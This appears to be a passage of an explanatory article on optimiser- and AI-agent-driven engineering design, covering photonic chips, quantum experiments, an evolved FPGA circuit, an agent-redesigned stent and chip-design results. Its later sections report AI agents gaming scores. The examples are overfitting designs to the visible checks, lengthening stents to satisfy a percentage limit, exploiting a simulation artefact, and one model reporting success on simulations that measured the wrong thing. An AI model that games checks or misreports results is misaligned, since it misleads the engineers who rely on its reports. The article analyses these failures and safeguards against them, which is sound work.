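Live Science's *'Beyond human intuition'* credited the designs to an AI algorithm. The preprint, *Inverse-Designed Silicon Nitride Nanophotonics* (2025), describes an iterative, gradient-based optimisation. The optimisation ran on a physics simulator, so there was no learned model whose errors the search could exploit. The equations for light are also very accurate for a known shape, so most of the remaining risk is that the etched shape will differ from the drawn one. The team attributes losses in the finished devices to fabrication flaws.

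The best measured mirrors reflect 98.5% of the light. Harvard SEAS says light bounces more than 100 times between a pair of them before it escapes, but at 98.5% per reflection the average would be about 67 bounces, and roughly a fifth of the light would remain after 100. The reported reflectivity and bounce count both describe good devices, but a manufacturer would also need to know how much the reflectivity varies across many chips.

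### Physics experiments designed by computer

AI can design whole experiments in the same way. In September 2026 an international team published a review in *Nature* on AI that proposes physics experiments. According to the University of Vienna's announcement of the review, *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments*, these proposals allow more precise results than human designs in several areas.

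One of the earliest programs came from Mario Krenn, then a student in Vienna. Krenn's group wanted an experiment that would produce a complex form of *entanglement*, in which measurements on separate particles are linked more closely than classical physics allows. Nobody could find a suitable arrangement of the equipment. Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger (2020) explain in *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* that this is hard because quantum effects defy intuition and the number of possible arrangements grows very rapidly with the number of parts.

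Krenn's program, MELVIN, works in four steps, which Krenn describes in *AI Finds A Way* (2026):

1. Combine elements from a toolbox of lasers, beam splitters, holographic plates and other laboratory parts.
2. Calculate what each element does to the light.
3. Check whether the light that comes out has the wanted entanglement.
4. If the result is interesting, add the whole arrangement to the toolbox as a new element, and start again.

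Krenn wrote the first version in a few hours and left it running overnight. By morning it had found a solution.

MELVIN uses no learned model either. It calculates the result from the known rule for each element. The calculation is exact for ideal equipment, but real mirrors absorb some light and real sources sometimes emit too many photons. Physicists have since built some of the designs. In 2018 Manuel Erhard, Krenn and colleagues in Vienna used an arrangement found by MELVIN to entangle three photons, each with three possible states. In 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University used a design from PyTheus, a later program from Krenn's group, to entangle photons that had never interacted.

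AdaQuantum is an exception among these programs. It combines evolutionary search with neural networks that predict an experiment's outcome, which greatly reduces the computation, according to *Anubuddhi* (2025), a paper on a newer design system. Physicists can recalculate the few best designs in full before building anything, so an error in the networks wastes computing time rather than months in the laboratory.

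The same paper credits PyTheus with more than 100 experimental configurations, but most entries in such a list exist only as calculations. Nobody has built any of the new layouts for gravitational-wave detectors, which use laser light to measure tiny stretches of space, so their predicted sensitivity is untested. Quanta Magazine reports that Rana Adhikari's team at Caltech let Krenn's software combine thousands of lenses, mirrors and lasers over hundreds of kilometres, and that the first designs seemed outlandish.

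The chip components and the entangled photons are therefore good evidence that an optimiser with an accurate simulator can produce designs that work when built. They are much weaker evidence that designs chosen by a learned model will work. A learned model helped to choose MatterGen's tantalum chromium oxide, which fell short of its target.

### Thompson's evolved circuit

Testing every candidate physically removes the simulator's error, but the result may still work only under the conditions of the test. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit directly on an FPGA, a chip made of small logic cells whose connections and functions a computer can set. He used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, which 1,800 bits describe completely.

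The circuit had to give one voltage for a tone of 1 kilohertz and another for a tone of 10 kilohertz. A clock would have made this easy, but the circuit had none. Its cells responded within 5 nanoseconds, and it had to distinguish signals that repeat every 1 and 0.1 milliseconds, which many people thought impossible. Evolution started with 50 random strings of bits. For each string, the computer configured the chip with it, played ten half-second tones and scored the string by the difference between the average output voltages for the two frequencies.

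The best circuit in the first generation output a constant voltage. After 220 generations the best one mostly copied its input, and after about 4,100 it separated the tones without visible error. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed the outputs of as many cells as he could without affecting the circuit's behaviour, which left 32. Some of these had no connection through which they could influence the output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse, and fixing one severely disrupted it. Thompson suspected that they acted through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling with their neighbours, effects that a designer's logic diagram would have left out.

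The circuit worked perfectly over the roughly 10 °C range to which the chip was exposed during evolution. At 43 °C and at 23.5 °C, the output began to flicker for one of the two tones, because the circuit's timing depended entirely on delays that change with temperature.

Thompson then loaded the final population onto another region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Thompson didn't test the circuit on a second chip, so we don't know how much worse it would have done on one. He expected trouble, though, because no two chips have exactly the same delays.

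To solve this, Thompson proposed robust optimisation on real chips instead of in a simulator. He planned to test every candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. The chips would run in parallel, so testing on ten would take no longer than testing on one. A carmaker could do something similar by measuring several prototypes at different ride heights and wind angles, but each prototype would take weeks to build, while a chip can be configured in a moment.

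### Designs that nobody can explain

Thompson could not say exactly how the circuit worked. Krenn had a similar problem in early 2016, when one of MELVIN's solutions made so little sense that he first suspected a bug in the program, according to Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived*. He had assumed that every photon source would contribute one pair of photons.

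The explanation came from graph theory, the mathematics of networks. Each detector is a dot, and each source is a line joining the two detectors that its photons reach. For example, four sources could join A–B, C–D, A–C and B–D. When two of these sources each emit a pair of photons, all four detectors click together if the two sources are A–B and C–D, or A–C and B–D. If nothing in the laboratory can reveal which of these happened, the light is in a combination of both, and that combination can be entangled. Once physicists understood this, they could draw new graphs and design further experiments by hand.

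*Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models* (Arlt, Duan and colleagues, 2024) tries to make such explanations easier to find. A language model writes a short program that produces a whole family of designs, for example one for each number of particles. People can read the program and see the pattern that the designs share. The method found previously unknown families, and it can save computing because larger designs need no new search. The University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* announced the paper's journal publication in 2026 and suggests that the method could also work in engineering. The method needs a pattern that a short program can express, and the best shape for a particular car body may not have one.

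Krenn and Champion (2026) regard the effect of automated discovery on scientific understanding as an open question for philosophers. It matters more to engineers whether they can predict how a design will behave in conditions they have not tested. They can simulate a photonic mirror with wider holes or at a higher temperature, even if nobody can explain why the holes are where they are. Thompson had no simulation that reproduced the circuit's hidden interactions, so only more measurements could show where it would fail.

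This difference affects approval. A regulator can accept a part based on tests without knowing why it works, but tests alone can support only modest claims. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one part in a million fails, about three million tests in a row must pass, by the same calculation as in an audit of champions. Even then, the result holds only for the conditions tested. Safety-critical parts therefore also need a trusted calculation or a known mechanism that connects the tests to other conditions. An unexplained shape with a reliable simulator can meet that standard, while a circuit like Thompson's would need strict limits on where and how it could be used.

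A manufacturer is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that nobody understood the design. Under the European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was negligent. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claim is likely to be right. A manufacturer may have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover, but this would be hard to argue if a simulation at a higher temperature would have exposed it.

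In the United States, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. An optimiser's records may contain thousands of alternatives, each with a predicted weight and stress. If the chosen part broke at its limit and the records include a design that was 2% heavier and much stronger, the injured person's lawyers could use it as their alternative design.

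## Giving the whole task to general AI agents

In most of the projects so far, people wrote the score, chose the design variables and set up the simulations, and the optimiser only picked the numbers. A general AI agent can take over much of that work. It is a large language model running inside a program that lets it write files, execute code and read the results. Asked to lower the car's drag coefficient from 0.300 without losing cabin volume, it could proceed like this:

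1. Read the requirements and turn them into a score and a list of limits.
2. Write code that draws the body from a set of dimensions.
3. Write the solver's input files, run the simulation and read the output.
4. Change the dimensions, or rewrite the drawing code if they can't produce the shape it wants.
5. If simulations are slow, fit a learned model to the results so far and search that first.
6. Repeat until the budget runs out, then report the best design.

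Step 4 goes beyond what an ordinary optimiser can do, because an agent that writes the drawing code can add the bumper duct that DrivAerML's 16 variables rule out. Much engineering software already accepts text as input. *A Case-Bundle Operating Model for Coding Agents in OpenFOAM-Based CFD* (2026) points out that OpenFOAM, a widely used open-source flow solver, keeps its settings, mesh scripts and logs in files that an agent can read and edit.

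### A stent redesigned in 15 simulations

Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a large part of this task. It had to redesign a magnesium stent, a small tube of zigzag struts that a balloon expands inside a narrowed vessel to hold the vessel open. The metal strains most at the 60 bends between struts, called crowns, and damage begins there. The score, Q, is the 90th percentile of the crown strains, so only six crowns exceed it. The new stent had to have a lower Q without ending up narrower inside, shortening more as it expands or using more metal.

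The researchers defined the score and the limits, set up the simulation and wrote the code that draws a stent from about 1,650 values. The agent read the strain in every crown, analysed the full results with its own Python code and proposed up to three new designs per round, each with a predicted Q. A separate program then built, meshed and simulated them, which took about two hours per design.

The agent lowered Q by 32%, from 0.1604 to 0.1085, in 15 simulations, including one of the original stent. The language-model calls cost $19. In the first round, the agent tried three ideas. Longer struts lowered Q by 15% but left the stent too narrow, wider crown tips with shorter struts raised Q, and new edge shapes on every crown lowered it by 24%, three quarters of the total improvement. The agent then developed the edge shapes further, lengthened the struts by a fifth and finally adjusted individual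 crowns.

Most designs repeated two or three crown shapes around the stent, so 27 to 40 values would describe them, and the search was smaller than the figure of 1,650 values suggests. The agent made this simplification itself, whereas an engineer usually makes it before handing a problem to an optimiser.

Starostina and colleagues also compared agents with conventional methods on two smaller problems, with similar budgets. Tosca, an industrial program, improves a shape by moving the points on the surface of its mesh.

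| Problem | Values the agent could set | Improvement by agents | Improvement by a conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crown | 4 | 10–22% | 9–15% (Bayesian optimisation) |
| Plate with a hole | up to 26 | 27–47% | 36% (Tosca) |
| Whole stent | about 1,650 | 32% | 10% (Tosca) |

The stent result makes the agent look somewhat better than it is, because Tosca was lowering the peak stress instead of Q and had no information about two of the limits. The researchers think an expert might get more out of Tosca. When Tosca started from a stent that the agent had proposed in a single call, the two together reached 20%. On the single crown, only one of six language models beat the typical Bayesian optimisation run in at least two of its three sessions.

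The improvement was smaller in a more detailed simulation, which included squeezing the stent onto the balloon beforehand and tracked damage in the metal. The researchers used it to test one of the agent's earlier designs, which had lowered Q by about 25% in the simpler simulation but lowered it by 14% in this one. The most damaged spot had 63% less damage, but the share of the metal past the damage threshold rose from 7.0% to 8.6%, squeezing the stent took about 16% more force, and neighbouring crowns touched when it was fully squeezed. The score did not cover these last three results. The detailed simulation also used a different magnesium alloy, so the simpler one's faults may not explain the whole difference. The researchers did not test the final stent in the detailed simulation.

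### When a specialised model is better

CANTO's network learned from 400 simulations of one kind of block and is useless for stents. The agent needed no stent data for training, but it had to run a two-hour simulation for every design it tried, and the whole run took 35 hours. For a single redesign, running 15 simulations is much less work than running 400. Only a learned model is fast enough for a studio like Jaguar Land Rover's, which does about 1,500 evaluations a day.

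Chip design also has specialised systems. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* describes NVCell, which lays out the small standard cells that make up a chip. It finishes overnight on one graphics processor, a job that used to take eight engineers about ten months. Another Nvidia system, PrefixRL, designed a 64-bit adder that takes up 25% less area than one from a standard design tool. Each system works only on its own kind of circuit.

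An agent can also use a learned model as one of its tools, as Sara did with a Gaussian process. Starostina and colleagues cite agents that designed electric motors by combining a learned model with simulation, and that did better than a search using simulation alone on the same budget.

### OpenAI's prototype device

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Accelerating engineering for the physical world* presented a small device for talking to Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI wanted to find out whether GPT-6 Astra could create a device without people changing anything directly. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI用GPT-6 Astra从头设计硬件* (2026), two employees supervised the design as a side project and finished it in less than a week. Astra worked out what the device had to do, designed the case and internal supports, chose the electronic components, laid out the circuit board and wrote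 the software. A contract manufacturer delivered a small batch of prototypes in less than a month.

The device would still need several rounds of review and changes before mass production. Astra had not always allowed for the limits of the manufacturer's equipment, details of assembly, or tolerances, which are the deviations that a drawing permits. If a lid and its opening are both 60 millimetres wide on the drawing and both vary a little in production, the lid will be too wide about half the time. A prototype run can hide such a mistake, because someone can sand down a few tight lids by hand.

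OpenAI also reported scores on BenchCAD 2.0, which tests whether a model can rebuild three-dimensional parts and assemblies and identify the connections on a circuit board. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.594 at its highest reasoning setting, and an unreleased internal model averaged 0.875. Other models have improved just as fast. *BenchCAD’s Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 0.835 with tools on version 2.1, nearly double the 0.444 of Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 scored 0.754 with the benchmark's standard set-up, so the tools also affect the score.

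These scores measure how well a model reproduces an existing part. Someone has already made the manufacturing decisions for that part, so a high score doesn't show that a model can make them for a new one.

### Circuits that reached silicon

OpenAI published its chip results on 18 November. The models rewrote RTL, the code that describes a digital circuit before software turns it into logic gates. Design tools from Synopsys then checked that each new version still did the same job, and estimated its power use, speed and area.

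The first project was Jalapeño, OpenAI's own chip for running AI models. Work on it with GPT-4o began in early 2025. 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026) lists the changes the model made. In the vector unit, it altered adders, multipliers, number conversion and the division of work into clock cycles. One new multiplier took up about 15% less area and needed one clock cycle instead of two. A new adder took up about 15% less area at the same speed. In the matrix unit, the model redesigned the arithmetic for multiplying and adding low-precision numbers. OpenAI estimates that the changes saved a total of about 13% of the cell area in the vector unit and 10% in the matrix unit.

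Jalapeño is a working chip, and OpenAI says that tests on it confirmed the improvements. Those tests can show that the new circuits work, but they can't confirm the area saving on their own, because it is a comparison with an older version of the design. OpenAI also reports that Jalapeño does 1.5 to 1.9 times more AI work per watt than the systems it was compared with. That ratio reflects the whole chip, including its memory and network, so it doesn't measure what the language model contributed.

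For AMD, the models worked on important blocks of a flagship graphics processor that engineers had already optimised heavily. The best result was a 14% improvement in power, performance and area. OpenAI says this amounts to about a year of normal progress in under five months. AMD has included some of the changes in designs it recently sent for manufacture and is saving others for later versions. The improvement was below 10% on blocks of AMD's next flagship central processor. These percentages apply to individual blocks, so if a block fills a fifth of a chip, making it 13% smaller saves only 2.6% of the chip's area.

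Digital circuits suit this approach unusually well. Software can often prove that two circuits give the same output for every possible input, while no such proof exists for the drag of a car. An agent can therefore try strange rearrangements of a circuit with little risk of breaking its function.

### Simulations that finish but are wrong

Agents that run flow simulations often produce unusable results. *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (2026) cites figures for ChatCFD, an agent tested on 315 cases, mostly from OpenFOAM's tutorials and wiki. It completed 82.1% of them, but scored 68.1% for physical fidelity, which covers the conditions, the physical models and features of the flow. If the two figures are comparable, about one completed simulation in six was physically wrong. *EasyFoam* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also found that completed runs often fail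 on numerical quality or on the quantity the user asked for.

Success rates for different agents are hard to compare because the tests define success differently. *SwarmFoam* (2026) reports that its agent passed 84% of 25 cases. *Towards LLM-enabled autonomous combustion research* (2026) reports that its agent, FlamePilot, succeeded on only 7 of 16 cases written by experts, although the previous best was 4. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026) reviews several of these tests. Some count a case as solved if it runs and passes a language model's check. Only one of the OpenFOAM tests it reviews compares the computed pressure and velocity with a reference solution.

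*A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (2026) found that geometry and meshing were among the hardest steps. It warns of errors that go unnoticed, such as a mesh that doesn't represent an obstacle properly. In a search for low drag, if the mesh left out a car's mirrors, the solver would finish normally and return a lower drag coefficient, and the agent would keep the design as an improvement.

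Both FlamePilot and the preliminary assessment date from early 2026, and newer language models probably do better. Even so, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that the best model scored 12% on a set of difficult professional tasks. Those tasks range from chip and hardware design to law and finance, so the overall score is weak evidence about engineering.

### Passing the visible checks

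*CADAgentBench* (Wu, 2026) provides the clearest independent evidence that agents exploit engineering scores. In its 200 tasks, built from real industrial parts and published standards, an agent must either rebuild a part or design one that carries given loads. While it works, the agent can view the part in 3D and run a structural solver. Afterwards, a separate program checks the geometry and applies loads that the agent has not seen. The best of 11 agents scored 75.0% overall. On the design tasks, agents fitted their parts too closely to the checks they could run, and the parts then failed the final checks.

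For example, a bracket has an arm 100 millimetres long with a solid rectangular cross-section of width b and height h. A downward force F at the end causes a stress of 6F × 100 / (bh²), and a sideways force F causes 6F × 100 / (hb²). The stress may not exceed 100 megapascals (MPa).

| Width × height (mm) | Metal | Stress from 1,000 newtons downwards | Stress from 500 newtons sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
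| 20 × 20 | 100% | 75 MPa | 38 MPa |
| 10 × 25 | 63% | 96 MPa | 120 MPa |

An agent that can test only the downward load will choose the second arm, which uses 37% less metal but fails under the sideways load. The solver is correct in both cases, but the score leaves out the sideways load.

OpenAI's processor test had a similar gap. Models had to write two small processors, either by improving existing code or by starting from a written specification. All five models scored higher when they started from the specification. But that version let them leave out performance counters and some extra instructions, 凤凰网 reports, so a higher score did not necessarily mean a better processor. OpenAI says future tests need stricter requirements, an area limit, and timing checks on the physical layout.

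The stent project produced two more examples. The original stent is 39 millimetres long and shortens by 1.33 millimetres, or 3.4%, when it expands. A 41-millimetre stent that shortens by the same amount loses only 3.2%, so a percentage limit is easier to meet with a longer stent. In early trials, two of the three answers from calls that identified the part as a stent lengthened it. Starostina and colleagues therefore set the limit in millimetres. The other example came from a call from which they had removed every mention of stents and physics. In the simulation, three fixed points hold the stent in place and add artificial strain to the crowns beside them. The model moved a link away from one of those crowns, which avoided the artificial strain without improving the stent, and Q did not fall.

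The agents in these cases took advantage of incomplete requirements or responded to an artefact of the set-up. None of them succeeded because of a programming error in a solver, as the vibrating robots did.

### Does general knowledge keep agents honest?

An ordinary optimiser has no information about cars beyond its score, so the passenger car ended up shrunken and almost touching the ground. A language model was trained on text about wheels, seats and ground clearance, so it should reject such a body without being told to. The call without physics gives this idea some support. Given the same numbers and the information that the part was a stent, the model proposed struts of uniform width, and Q fell by 7.5%, as it had predicted. But the researchers made that call only once, and information about stents did not stop the model from lengthening them.

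General knowledge helps less when a result is wrong but plausible. In another experiment, Starostina and colleagues swapped the strain results between crowns of the same type and let the agent continue. It then named 18 crowns it expected to be the most strained in its next designs. Fourteen were among the five highest in the swapped results, and only one was among the true five. This is good evidence that the agent uses its simulations and doesn't just recite textbook advice. It also suggests an agent will follow a simulator whose errors look reasonable, although a human engineer might have been fooled too.

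Agents may not look at their designs carefully either. *Can It Actually Work?* (2026) tested them on 46 families of mechanisms and found that they relied mainly on CAD code and simulation and made little use of rendered images. An agent that reads only the predicted score might miss two crossing surfaces that a person would notice in a picture of the glider wing.

Agents can also try more designs than people can. If ten agents each use the same learned model to pick the best of 100 car bodies, and the engineer takes the best of the ten, the result is the same as one search of 1,000 bodies. With the error of 0.004 from the earlier example, and bodies that are all equally good, the overestimate for the chosen body grows from 0.010 to 0.013. In the stent project, each score used one of the agent's simulations, so it had only 14 attempts. When the researchers rebuilt the winning stent with a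 new mesh, Q was 0.1088 instead of 0.1085, so luck in the meshing explained almost none of the improvement.

In 12 of 14 cases, the agent predicted a lower, and therefore better, Q than the stent achieved. From the fourth round on, however, the error was at most 0.0035, within the normal variation between meshes. Weaker models made worse mistakes. When Starostina and colleagues let language models set up the simulation for a bar whose best shape is known, five of the six models produced a working study in most of their sessions. The weakest model accepted simulations that ran but measured the wrong thing, and it reported success.

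*Done Is Not Correct* (2026) uses a simple safeguard against such reports. A separate program measures the finished part and returns its size, volume and holes, but not the target values or whether the part meets them. The agent can't declare the job done until it has received these measurements for its final version, but it can still misread the requirements.

A carmaker can therefore give an agent a lot of freedom to propose shapes, but should not let it certify them. The engineers would set the drag target and the minimum cabin volume before the first simulation, and reserve some crosswinds and ride heights for a final check with their own mesh. They can reject an absurd body at a glance, but if a normal-looking car's predicted drag coefficient is 0.010 too low, neither a person nor a language model will find the error without another simulation or a wind-tunnel test.
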